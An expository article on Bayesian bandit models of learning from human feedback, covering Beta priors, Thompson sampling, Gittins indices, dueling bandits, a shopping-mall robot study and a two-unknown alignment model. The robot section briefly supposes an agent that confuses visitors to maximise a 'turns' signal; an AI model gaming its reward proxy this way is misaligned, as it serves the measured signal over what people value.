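# Bayesian bandit models of learning from human feedback with Beta priors

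## Bandit problems, yes-or-no outcomes and Beta priors

Bayesian bandit models of learning from human feedback describe an agent that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options, receives a yes or no after each choice, and uses those answers to improve later choices. The agent might be a program that recommends films or a trial protocol that assigns patients to treatments. Each option's probability of success is unknown at the start. In models that include a person, the probability that the person approves is also unknown. The agent represents its belief about each unknown probability with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that work like counts of past yeses and noes.

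The models grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, which goes back to William Thompson's work on clinical trials in 1933.

### The bandit problem and regret

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In the story behind the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) reduces this story to a set of options, called arms, and a number of rounds T. In each round, the agent picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward.

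The simplest reward is a Bernoulli outcome, which is 1 with a fixed probability p and 0 otherwise. Examples include whether a visitor clicks on a headline and whether a patient recovers. Since p is also the arm's average reward, an agent that knew p for every arm would have nothing left to learn and would always take the arm with the highest p.

Regret measures how far a real agent falls short of that. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe it as what an agent loses by having to learn, compared with acting optimally from the first round. Write pₘₐₓ for the probability of the best arm and qₜ for the probability of the arm the agent takes in round t. Then regret after T rounds is

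R(T) = T · pₘₐₓ − (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T)

If three arms have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each round on the worst arm loses 0.2 in expected reward compared with the best arm, and a thousand such rounds lose 200. The formula for this loss uses the arms' probabilities, not the observed outcomes. In models that give the agent a penalty for asking a person a question, the penalty also counts as lost reward.

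How regret grows with T matters more than its size at any one moment. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing the same amount per round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives √(AT) as the optimal rate for A arms, and at that rate the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Reaching it is hard because the agent's own choices determine which data it gets. An arm may look poor only because the agent has tried it too few times, and testing it further uses rounds that could have gone to the current favourite. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a greedy agent, which ignores this problem and always takes the arm with the highest estimated probability of success. They ran it ten thousand times on the three arms above, for a thousand rounds each time, and it did not always end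 up on the best arm.

Every estimate starts at 0.5. Suppose the agent first tries the worst arm, which gives a 1 with probability 0.7, and gets a 1 twice in a row. The estimate for that arm rises while the other two stay at 0.5 for lack of data, so the agent has no reason to switch. Further play brings the estimate close to 0.7, which is still above 0.5. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the arm it started with, it switches only when zeros outnumber ones. By the standard gambler's-ruin formula, the chance of that ever happening is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, so an agent that starts on the worst arm has a 4/7 chance of never leaving it.

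### The Beta update

To avoid the trap, an agent needs to track how uncertain each estimate is as well as the estimate itself. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b does both. Its density, the curve that shows how plausible each value of p is, has the form

f(p) = C · pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

where C is whatever constant makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The mean is a/(a+b).

Bayes' rule turns a belief held before an observation (the prior) into a belief held after it (the posterior): multiply the old density by the probability of what happened, then rescale. An arm with probability p produces a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p. Hence, leaving out the constants:

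- after a 1: p · pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ = pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, which is Beta(a+1, b)
- after a 0: (1 − p) · pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ = pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ, which is Beta(a, b+1)

The posterior is again a Beta distribution, a property called conjugacy, and each outcome adds one to one of its two parameters. After s ones and f zeros, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a+s, b+f). Slivkins proves more generally that the posterior from one round can serve as the prior for the next, and that the order of the rounds doesn't affect the result. The agent can therefore discard its history and keep only the two totals.

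At Beta(1, 1) both exponents are zero, so the curve is flat and every value of p is equally plausible. An agent that starts with this uniform prior and later holds Beta(a, b) has seen a − 1 ones and b − 1 zeros, which is why Russo and colleagues use the term "pseudo-counts".

The uniform prior sets the expected success rate at one half, which is far too high for, say, clicks on a banner advertisement. Russo and colleagues suggest fitting a prior to past advertisements instead. Their example, Beta(1, 100), makes click rates above 0.05 very unlikely. An agent with a uniform prior would need 99 straight failures to reach the same belief. In their simulations of three arms with low success rates, the agent learned more slowly and incurred more regret with a uniform prior than with one matching the distributions that generated the rates.

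Two beliefs can have the same mean but differ greatly in certainty. Starting from a uniform prior, one 1 and one 0 give Beta(2, 2), while nineteen of each give Beta(20, 20). Both have mean 0.5. The variance of a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean m is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). After n observations from a uniform prior, this equals m(1 − m)/(n + 3), the form used in *Approximate information maximization for bandit games* (2023). The standard deviation is therefore 0.224 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.078 for Beta(20, 20), and the probability that p exceeds 0.6 is 0.35 and about 0.10, respectively. Observing another 1 would raise the mean to 0.60 for Beta(2, 2) but only to 0.51 for Beta(20, 20).

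The amount of data behind an estimate can determine which arm is worth trying. Russo and colleagues imagine an agent that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm only five times, with 2 successes. With uniform priors, the posterior means of the second and third arms are close, at 0.40 and 0.43. But the second arm has practically no chance of being the best of the three, while the third has a chance of about 0.18. A greedy agent would choose neither. Thompson sampling draws one value per arm from the posterior and takes the arm with the highest draw, so it would try the third arm in about 18% of such rounds and the second almost never.

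### How much one answer teaches

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an observation. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability q is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For a yes-or-no outcome, it peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, for a fair coin and falls to 0 when the outcome is certain.

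Take a single observation under Beta(1, 1). Averaged over the whole belief, the chance of a 1 is one half, so the agent's uncertainty about the next outcome is ln 2. Part of that would remain even for someone who knew p, because a coin of known bias still lands unpredictably. This irreducible part is the average of H(p) over all p from 0 to 1. The integral of p ln p over that range is −1/4, the other term contributes the same amount, and the average comes to 1/2. The rest is what the outcome can reveal about p:

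information gain = ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats

When the belief about p changes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2), its entropy drops by ln 2 − 1/2.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, derive the gain from one observation under any Beta(a, b):

1/(a+b) + ln(a+b) − ψ(a+b) + (a/(a+b)) · (ψ(a) − ln a) + (b/(a+b)) · (ψ(b) − ln b)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When a = b the expression simplifies to 1/(2a) + ln 2 − (1/a + 1/(a+1) + … + 1/(2a−1)), which anyone can check by hand. For whole-number a and b they also give bounds that are much easier to use:

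1/(4(a+b)) ≤ information gain ≤ 1/(2(a+b))

They establish these results partly by numerical checks. The lower bound needs the restriction to whole numbers because at Beta(0.1, 10) the formula gives 0.019 nats, less than the 0.025 the bound would require.

| Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | Gain from the next outcome (nats) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
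| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.0123 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 |
| Beta(4, 36) | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.0120 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 |

The last two rows have the same total, a + b = 40, and nearly the same gain, although one arm is expected to succeed half the time and the other a tenth of the time. The gain depends mostly on how many outcomes the agent has already seen. A lower bound based on variance also shows the decline. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) includes a general lemma that relates the variance of an unknown probability to the information in one outcome. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version, in which the gain is at least twice the variance. For the three beliefs with mean 0.5, this bound is 0.167, 0.100 and 0.0122, not far below the exact values.

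The chain rule, which *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) applies to a related model, implies that information gains from successive rounds add up. With a uniform prior, the bounds put the expected total gain from the first hundred observations of an arm between 1.05 and 2.10 nats. The next hundred add at most 0.34 nats. The total still grows without limit, and Jeon and Van Roy point out that learning such a probability exactly would take infinite information.

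The gain defined here is information about the probability of a single arm. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) uses the same name for information about which arm is best. The two can differ because another trial of an arm that is almost certainly inferior still improves the estimate of that arm's probability but hardly helps to identify the best arm.

### What the model assumes about its data

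The Beta update is exact if each arm's probability stays fixed, outcomes are independent draws, and the arms are unrelated. When one of these conditions fails, the update still runs without any sign of error. The totals keep growing, and the agent becomes more confident whether or not the evidence justifies it.

Suppose the agent's belief about a person's chance of saying yes is Beta(20, 20), and the true chance jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. Ten more answers, nine of them yes, bring the belief to Beta(29, 21). Its mean is 0.58, still far below 0.9, yet its standard deviation has fallen from 0.078 to 0.069. Urteaga and Wiggins (2019) study arms that drift in this way in *(Sequential) Importance Sampling Bandits*. They note that an earlier remedy, discounting the Beta parameters over time, works well only with careful tuning for each case, and they propose simulation methods instead.

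Dependence between answers causes a similar problem. If someone answers yes once and then repeats it nine times to be consistent, the agent updates from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(11, 1), with mean 0.92. The ten answers provide only as much evidence as one, which would justify Beta(2, 1), with mean 0.67.

Slivkins shows that the posterior does not depend on the rule the agent used to choose arms, as long as the agent conditions on the full history. A partial history can mislead because the posterior may then depend on that rule. For example, if an agent returns to an arm only after a success, someone who sees only the second pull can infer that the first succeeded.

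Slivkins proves that independent priors let the agent update each arm separately, which keeps the computation trivial. But the agent then learns nothing about the next thriller from a yes about one thriller. Links between arms matter in an example from Russo and colleagues, where a service recommends driving routes, many of which share roads, and each driver reports only whether the route was desirable. The simple update no longer works in that case, so they use approximations. Convenience is a good part of the Beta distribution's appeal, since exact posteriors exist for only a few reward models, including the Bernoulli model, as Urteaga and Wiggins note.

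### Four views of a piece of feedback

Whether a person's answers meet these conditions depends partly on what an answer represents. In the route example, the driver's rating is the reward that the agent tries to maximise. Jeon and Van Roy treat an answer as a measurement of a hidden preference, and the agent incurs a penalty for each one. On another view, an answer is a report from a teacher, meaning anyone who supplies feedback, and the agent has to allow for differences in teachers' reliability. An answer may also be the behaviour of a person who is still learning what they like, and their next answer may differ for that reason alone.

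## Feedback as the reward itself

In the simplest of the four views, a person's approval is the reward. A thumbs-up on a film gives the agent a reward of 1, a thumbs-down gives it 0, and the agent tries to get as many thumbs-up as it can. An arm's value is the probability that the person approves of it (the preference probability, θ). The agent doesn't need to infer a hidden quantity behind the answer.

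There is a good case for this view. A viewer is usually the best available authority on whether they enjoyed a film, so a service that wants satisfied viewers can reasonably count satisfied viewers. The agent needs no theory of the person, only two totals per arm. And because every choice brings back an answer, the agent never has to decide whether to ask. It learns from the same actions that earn it reward. (Once asking costs reward, this convenience disappears and the method described next can fail.)

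### Thompson sampling

What remains is the problem of choosing an arm. Thompson sampling solves it with three steps per round:

1. For every arm, draw one number at random from its Beta posterior.
2. Take the arm with the highest number.
3. Observe the answer and update that arm's posterior.

Suppose a person has liked one arm 3 times out of 4, and the agent has never tried a second arm. With uniform priors, the agent's beliefs about the two arms are Beta(4, 2) and Beta(1, 1), with means of 0.67 and 0.5. A greedy agent would choose the first arm. Under Thompson sampling, if the draw for the first arm is x, the draw for the untried arm exceeds it with probability 1 − x. The average of 1 − x under Beta(4, 2) is 1 − 4/6, so the agent chooses the untried arm one time in three.

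If the agent tries the second arm and gets a yes, its belief about that arm becomes Beta(2, 1), and the chance of choosing the arm again rises to 11/21, or 0.52. After a no, the chance falls to 1/7, or 0.14, and three noes in a row would lower it to about 0.04. After repeated noes the agent rarely chooses the arm, though it never formally rules it out.

The probability that the untried arm is the better of the two, given the evidence so far, is also one in three. Thompson sampling always chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. Russo and colleagues contrast this with the common method of acting greedily in most rounds and picking an arm uniformly at random in the rest. That method explores an arm that is almost certainly inferior as often as one the agent has barely tried.

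They also warn against misreading step 1, in which the agent draws a plausible success probability rather than simulating a yes or a no. The difference matters most when there is plenty of data. If the agent knows almost exactly that two arms have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, draws from the posteriors will nearly always favour the first. If it instead simulated one answer per arm and broke ties by coin toss, it would keep choosing the worse arm 40% of the time.

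Researchers largely ignored Thompson sampling for decades after it was proposed. Interest revived after two influential articles showed how well it performed in practice. Russo and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

### How much reward the agent can lose

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that with A arms and T rounds, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most

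14 · √(AT)

This bound holds for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1, as long as the agent uses that prior and the arms' probabilities are drawn from it. No algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor, since for some priors every algorithm loses at least √(AT)/20.

The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the agent's sampled probabilities have the same distribution as the true ones, so the arm it picks has the same distribution as the best arm. The proof then gives every arm an optimistic score, equal to its observed average plus a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. On average, the chosen arm's score equals the best arm's score. Expected regret is therefore the expected amount by which the best arm's true value exceeds its score, plus the expected amount by which the chosen arm's score exceeds its true value. The first part is small because an optimistic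 score is rarely too low, and the second because the margin soon becomes narrow for an arm that the agent keeps choosing. Bubeck and Liu bound the two parts by 6√(AT) and 7.6√(AT).

An agent cannot lose more than 1 per round, so the constant makes the bound uninformative until T exceeds 196 times the number of arms, which is 1,176 rounds for six arms. The bound also applies only to regret averaged over the prior. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a bound of order √(AT ln T) that covers Beta priors and holds for each fixed set of probabilities, but it has an extra logarithmic factor.

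### The Gittins index

Thompson sampling is a good rule but not the best one. An exact solution exists for an agent that discounts future reward, counting a yes received t rounds from now as γᵗ for some γ below 1. The whole future is worth 10 rounds of reward with γ = 0.9, and 100 with γ = 0.99.

The solution compares each uncertain arm with a fixed reward λ that the agent can collect in each round instead of playing the arm. If λ is low, the agent should play the arm, partly for the reward and partly to find out whether the arm is good. If λ is high, it should take the fixed reward, and it will never switch back because it learns nothing more about the arm. The arm's Gittins index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between the two options.

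Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, gives the recursion for yes-or-no rewards. Write m for the mean a/(a+b), and V(a, b) for what access to the uncertain arm is worth over and above the sure reward:

V(a, b) = max{ 0, m − λ + γ · [ m · V(a+1, b) + (1 − m) · V(a, b+1) ] }

The index is the smallest λ for which V(a, b) is zero. For the two arms in the example above, the result depends on γ:

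| Belief | Mean | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 2), liked 3 times in 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Beta(1, 1), untried | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) prove that a policy is optimal if and only if it always takes an arm with the highest index. So the less patient agent should stay with the familiar arm, and the more patient one should try the new arm. Thompson sampling would try the new arm one time in three in both cases, because none of its three steps refers to the future.

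For Beta beliefs, difficulty of computation is no longer a serious objection to the index, although it has a reputation for being hard to compute because the recursion never reaches a final state. Edwards cuts the recursion off after a few hundred steps, where discounting has made the remainder negligible. With this method, Edwards tabulated the index for 5,151 states to an accuracy of 0.0001 in just over four minutes on one processor core.

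The more serious problem is that the theorem is "rather fragile", in Scully and Terenin's words. It requires discounting, and playing one arm must reveal nothing about the others. With a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, the index rule is no longer exactly optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a two-round example with normally distributed rewards, in which the rule switches to the second arm once that arm's estimated mean passes 0.082, when it should wait until 0.116. In simulations with two arms and short horizons, though, the rule and the true optimum behaved almost identically. Dependence between the arms is a worse problem, since Bubeck and Liu call the search for an optimal strategy in that case computationally hopeless in general. This is one reason to settle for Thompson sampling.

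### When the answer is a comparison

Many people find it easier to say which of two films they preferred than to judge each one alone. The dueling bandit problem covers this kind of feedback. In each round the agent shows a person two arms, i and j, and the person prefers i with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines a round's regret in the usual way, as the average amount by which the best arm's probability of beating each of the two arms shown exceeds one half. If the best arm would win with probability 0.6 against one and 0.7 against the other, the regret for that round is 0.15.

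This still treats feedback as the reward itself, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers. Oddly, the agent can avoid loss only by comparing the best arm with itself, which gives it no new information.

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, designed an algorithm around this. It keeps a separate Beta posterior for every pair of arms. If i has beaten j eight times and lost twice, the belief about pᵢⱼ is Beta(9, 3). Each round then proceeds as follows:

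1. Compute a confidence interval for each pair. Count how many opponents each arm could still plausibly beat, and keep only the arms with the highest count.
2. Draw one value per pair from the posteriors. Among the arms kept in step 1, the first candidate is the one that beats the most opponents according to these draws.
3. Draw new values for the pairs that include the first candidate, and set the value for the candidate against itself at exactly one half. Leave out any arm that has already beaten the candidate beyond reasonable doubt. The arm with the highest remaining value is the second candidate.
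4. Show the two candidates and add the result to that pair's posterior.

Once the agent is confident that the first candidate beats everything else, nearly all the draws in step 3 fall below one half, and the agent compares the candidate with itself. While the agent is still uncertain, the draw for some rival will often exceed one half, and the agent compares the candidate with that rival.

The confidence intervals guard against getting stuck on the wrong first candidate. Suppose arm 1 beats every other arm with probability only 0.501, while arm 2 loses to arm 1 but always beats the rest. Arm 2 will collect the most wins in the draws, and without step 1 the agent may keep it as first candidate for a very long time. Wu and Liu tested a version without the intervals and found that its regret could grow in proportion to T on some problems. On most realistic problems, step 1 seldom eliminated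 any arms.

Wu and Liu prove that regret grows at most in the order of A² log T. The order improves to A log T + A² log log T if one arm beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), and in most practical cases without one. Both rates grow more slowly with T than √(AT), but their constants become very large when two arms are nearly tied. In one of their test problems, a pair splits 50.4 to 49.6, and over a million rounds the term for that pair alone allows about 1.8 million comparisons.

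The experiments are more informative than the bounds here. Wu and Liu used data on 136 search-engine ranking functions, taking two sets of five for the main tests. They simulated answers from the resulting table of preferences and compared their method with nine others over 500 runs. In the set with a Condorcet winner, double Thompson sampling had much lower regret than all nine. In the other set, three arms tied for the most wins, and the basic version had higher regret than one rival because it kept switching among the three. A refined version that breaks ties by estimated regret had lower regret than that rival and less than a tenth of the regret of an older method based on confidence bounds. The standard deviation of its regret was 13% of the mean, against almost 200% for the rival. The simulated users' preferences never changed and their answers were independent, so the tests compare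 algorithms but don't show how real people would respond.

An agent that keeps regret low by maximising approval gathers little evidence about the arms it rarely chooses. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (Saxena, Chen and Liu, 2021) compared double Thompson sampling with showing pairs at random, using 5,000 simulated studies per condition with three or five arms. Double Thompson sampling gave almost every simulated participant the best arm. But it needed more participants to detect differences between arms reliably, and it led to more false findings of a difference between two arms when all arms were equally good.

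### The cost of treating pairs as unrelated

With a separate posterior for each pair, five arms need ten posteriors, and 136 ranking functions would need 9,180. The agent also cannot use results from one pair to learn about another. Suppose A has beaten B in eight of ten comparisons, B has beaten C in eight of ten, and A has never been compared with C. The first two posteriors have a mean of 0.75, but the belief about A against C is still Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5.

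The alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each arm a single strength and sets the odds of i beating j equal to the ratio of their strengths. If the odds are three to one for A against B and for B against C, they are nine to one for A against C, a probability of 0.9. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) combines this model with double Thompson sampling, so that every comparison informs the estimates for all arms. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses double Thompson sampling, to pick pairs of responses when collecting preference data for language models.

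The separate posteriors can also be inconsistent with each other. In a single set of draws, A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. With three untried arms, such a cycle occurs a quarter of the time. With five, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of wins correspond to a ranking, so 88% of the initial sets of draws contain a cycle.

Assuming that preferences are consistent greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a condition under which, if A is better than B and B is better than C, A beats C by at least the larger of the other two margins. Under that condition, one algorithm finds an approximately best arm with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of arms, whereas the number of pairs grows with its square. But the assumption fails in Wu and Liu's second set of ranking functions, where the first beats the third, the third beats the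 second, and the second beats the first. A model with one strength per arm cannot represent this cycle however much data it gets, but a model with a separate posterior for each pair can. The shared model therefore converges on a wrong answer when preferences contain real cycles, although separate posteriors waste comparisons when preferences are close to a ranking.

### A robot that learned how to speak

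The main weakness of treating feedback as reward is that the agent learns to produce whatever the chosen signal measures, largely regardless of the algorithm. Song, Okafuji and colleagues tested this in a field study, *What you reward is what you learn*, published in March 2026. They placed a small humanoid robot called Sota beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. They recorded more than 1,400 encounters.

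The robot had six arms: slow, normal or fast speech, each with either concise or detailed answers. It chose among them by Thompson sampling with Beta posteriors. Song and colleagues ran the procedure separately for three definitions of success:

- **Rating:** the visitor gave the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7.
- **Closure:** the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks.
- **Turns:** the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

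Visitors entered the ratings on a tablet. For the other two signals, three of the researchers watched the encounters remotely and voted. Each run was to start with five trials per arm, followed by 450 encounters in which the algorithm chose the arm. In a further run of 450 encounters, the robot picked arms uniformly, without learning. The table shows how many times the robot used each style and the share of successes.

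| Style | Rating run | Closure run | Turns run | Uniform run: rating / closure / turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 44 (41%) | 96 (33%) | 198 (60%) | 42% / 27% / 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 39 (49%) | 9 (0%) | 8 (25%) | 40% / 29% / 51% |
| Normal, concise | 98 (63%) | 148 (39%) | 99 (56%) | 63% / 24% / 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 240 (61%) | 105 (36%) | 18 (50%) | 57% / 43% / 64% |
| Fast, concise | 16 (38%) | 114 (39%) | 27 (44%) | 74% / 50% / 67% |
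| Fast, detailed | 43 (56%) | 8 (0%) | 117 (60%) | 72% / 47% / 76% |
| All | 480 (57%) | 480 (36%) | 467 (57%) | 58% / 37% / 58% |

The robot learned to favour a different speaking style under each definition of success. It mostly spoke at normal speed and in detail when success was defined by ratings, most often at normal speed and concisely when it was defined by closure, and settled on slow, concise speech when it was defined by turns. Fast, detailed speech took up a quarter of the run based on turns and less than 2% of the run based on closure. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success determines which style the robot learns.

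The results support a weaker version of that claim. Several styles scored almost the same. In the closure run, four finished between 33% and 39%, and the two leaders in the turns run were tied. The runs also took place on different days and floors, so the visitors were different. The uniform run is the best check because its trial counts are identical for all three signals, which suggests that the researchers scored the same encounters three ways. In that run, the two fast styles came first and second under every signal. The rankings of other styles still differed, with normal, concise speech third for ratings and last for closure, but they differed less than the three learned policies did.

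The uniform run also matched or slightly beat Thompson sampling on overall success under all three definitions. Song and colleagues caution against that comparison because they ran the uniform condition mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays. If holiday visitors like fast speech and weekday visitors don't, the success probabilities were not fixed, and the Beta update was averaging over two populations. Early bad luck may also have contributed, since the closure run dropped fast, detailed speech after eight trials without a success, while the same style succeeded 47% of the time in the uniform run. The 480 encounters were also well short of the 1,176 needed for the general regret guarantee to be informative with six arms.

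The deeper problem is that, however these comparisons turn out, an agent using this model cannot check whether its feedback signal tracks what people value. A visitor who speaks twice may be enjoying the conversation or may not have understood the first answer, but the turns signal is 1 in both cases. Even the rating signal depended on a decision by the researchers, who set the threshold for success at 6 because visitors had rated earlier robots generously. A threshold of 5 would have made most encounters successes. Whether ratings track what people value is an empirical question with its own evidence, but the agent's posterior contains only counts of the chosen signal. A robot that confused people into asking again could therefore reach zero regret on the turns signal while its posteriors grew steadily more certain.

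## Feedback as a paid measurement of a hidden preference

The robot in the shopping mall received a success signal after every encounter. Other agents can see what happened but not whether anyone wanted it. For example, an agent that books winter weekend trips for one person can check whether it snowed at the destination, but not whether the person was pleased. Snow is welcome at a ski resort and may be a nuisance on a city break. The agent can ask, but every question takes up the person's time.

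Jeon and Van Roy model this kind of situation with two unknown probabilities for each arm, one about the environment and one about the person. The agent learns about the environment by pulling the arm and about the person by asking. It never observes the reward it has earned.

### The two-unknown model

The model, which Jeon and Van Roy call the beta-Bernoulli bandit alignment problem, has N arms and N matching queries. In each round, the agent does one of two things:

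- It takes an arm and observes an outcome, which is 1 with probability φ (the arm's outcome probability) and 0 otherwise.
- It asks the query for an arm and observes an answer, which is yes with probability θ (the preference probability for that arm) and no otherwise.

Every arm has its own φ and θ. All 2N probabilities are independent, and the agent starts with a Beta(1, 1) belief about each. In the travel example, φ is the chance of snow at a destination, and θ is the chance that the person says yes when the agent asks whether they would like snow there.

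A query has a reward of −1. Taking an arm has a reward of θ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θ if it is 0, so the preference probability also serves as the value of outcome 1. Averaged over the two outcomes, the arm's expected reward is

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ)

An arm's reward lies between 0 and 1, so even the worst arm gives a higher immediate reward than a query, which gives −1. The regret from one query is 1 plus the best arm's reward, or 1.8 if that reward is 0.8.

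The same formula is easier to read when rearranged:

1/2 + 2(φ − 1/2)(θ − 1/2)

An arm's average reward is above one half when φ and θ are on the same side of one half, meaning that the more likely outcome is also the one the person prefers. Jeon and Van Roy describe the best arm as the one whose outcomes and preferences are most "aligned". Alignment in this sense doesn't require φ to equal θ. If θ is 0.7, an arm with φ = 0.7 has an average reward of 0.58, while an arm that always produces outcome 1 has an average reward of 0.7.

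The agent knows these rules and tries to maximise its long-run average reward. The reward must be hidden from the agent. After outcome 1 the reward equals θ, so an agent that saw that reward even once would know the preference for that arm exactly and have no reason to ask about it.

### Why outcomes and answers stay separate

Suppose the agent has taken an arm and seen s ones and f zeros, and has asked about it and heard y yeses and n noes. For given values of φ and θ, the probability of this evidence is

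φˢ(1 − φ)ᶠ · θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ

As in the ordinary bandit problem, the agent's rule for choosing actions doesn't affect the posterior. With flat priors, the posterior is the product of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution for φ and a Beta(1 + y, 1 + n) distribution for θ. Outcomes change only the belief about φ, and answers change only the belief about θ. The agent's whole belief consists of 2N separate Beta distributions, which it can store as 4N numbers.

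This works because the agent sees outcomes and answers separately. Suppose it saw only whether an outcome matched what the person wanted, which has probability φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ). After one match, the marginal belief about each probability would still be uniform, but the two probabilities would have a correlation of one third. A product of Beta distributions cannot represent this correlation, and further matches would make the belief more complicated.

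Independence also makes the expected reward easy to calculate. The agent puts the posterior means of φ and θ into the reward formula.

### Ten outcomes and two answers

Suppose a destination had snow on nine of ten visits. The belief about φ is then Beta(10, 2), with mean 0.833. If the person has said yes twice, the belief about θ is Beta(3, 1), with mean 0.75. The expected reward is

0.833 × 0.75 + 0.167 × 0.25 = 0.667

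Other combinations of evidence give the following results.

| Evidence about the arm | Mean of φ | Mean of θ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 ones in 10 outcomes, no answers | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No outcomes, 2 yeses | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A single 1 and a single yes | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 9 ones in 10 outcomes, 2 yeses | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 9 ones in 10 outcomes, 2 noes | 0.833 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
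| 1 one in 10 outcomes, 2 noes | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.667 |

Without any answers, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the outcomes. Even if the agent visited two destinations a million times each and found snow on 90% of visits to one and 10% of visits to the other, it would have no reason to prefer either. As far as it knows, the person is just as likely to dislike snow in each place as to like it. The agent therefore can't learn which of two arms is better from environment data alone. It can't learn this from answers alone either, as the third row shows.

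Outcomes still show where asking the person could matter. If φ is close to one half, the arm's expected reward is about one half whatever the person likes. If φ is 0.9, the expected reward could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on θ.

In the worked example, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the person. The standard deviation of the arm's reward is 0.145. Learning that φ is exactly 0.833 would reduce it only to 0.129, while learning that θ is exactly 0.75 would reduce it to 0.052.

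Outcomes alone are useless only if the prior for θ has a mean of exactly one half. An agent might instead start from Beta(3, 1) because earlier customers mostly wanted snow. Without asking any questions, it would then value an arm at 0.667 after nine ones in ten outcomes and at 0.333 after one in ten. A real service would usually have some such knowledge, so questions would often be less necessary in practice than they are under the uniform prior.

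### The case for two unknowns

Jeon and Van Roy object that much work on aligning AI systems with people's interests studies learning from feedback in isolation, as if the agent already knew how the world responds to its actions. They argue that neither people nor AI systems will ever know their environment completely, so an agent has to explore the environment and the person's preferences at the same time while still earning reward. The person in their model doesn't need to know φ either, just as someone can want snow without knowing the forecast.

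Their main target is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot serves a human whose goal it must infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives both players the same reward, which depends on a parameter, also written θ, that only the human can see. In each round, both players observe the state of the world, choose their actions, and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state according to probabilities set in the game's definition.

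Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers only that θ is below one half. It acts on the average of the remaining values of θ, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best solution for both players,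 the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

The person in the two-unknown model cannot teach in this way, because they say yes with probability θ regardless of what the agent knows. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes this as the difference between a passive oracle and an active partner. Jeon and Van Roy's model allows the environment to be unknown, but it leaves out teaching, which could give the agent much more information than yes-or-no answers.

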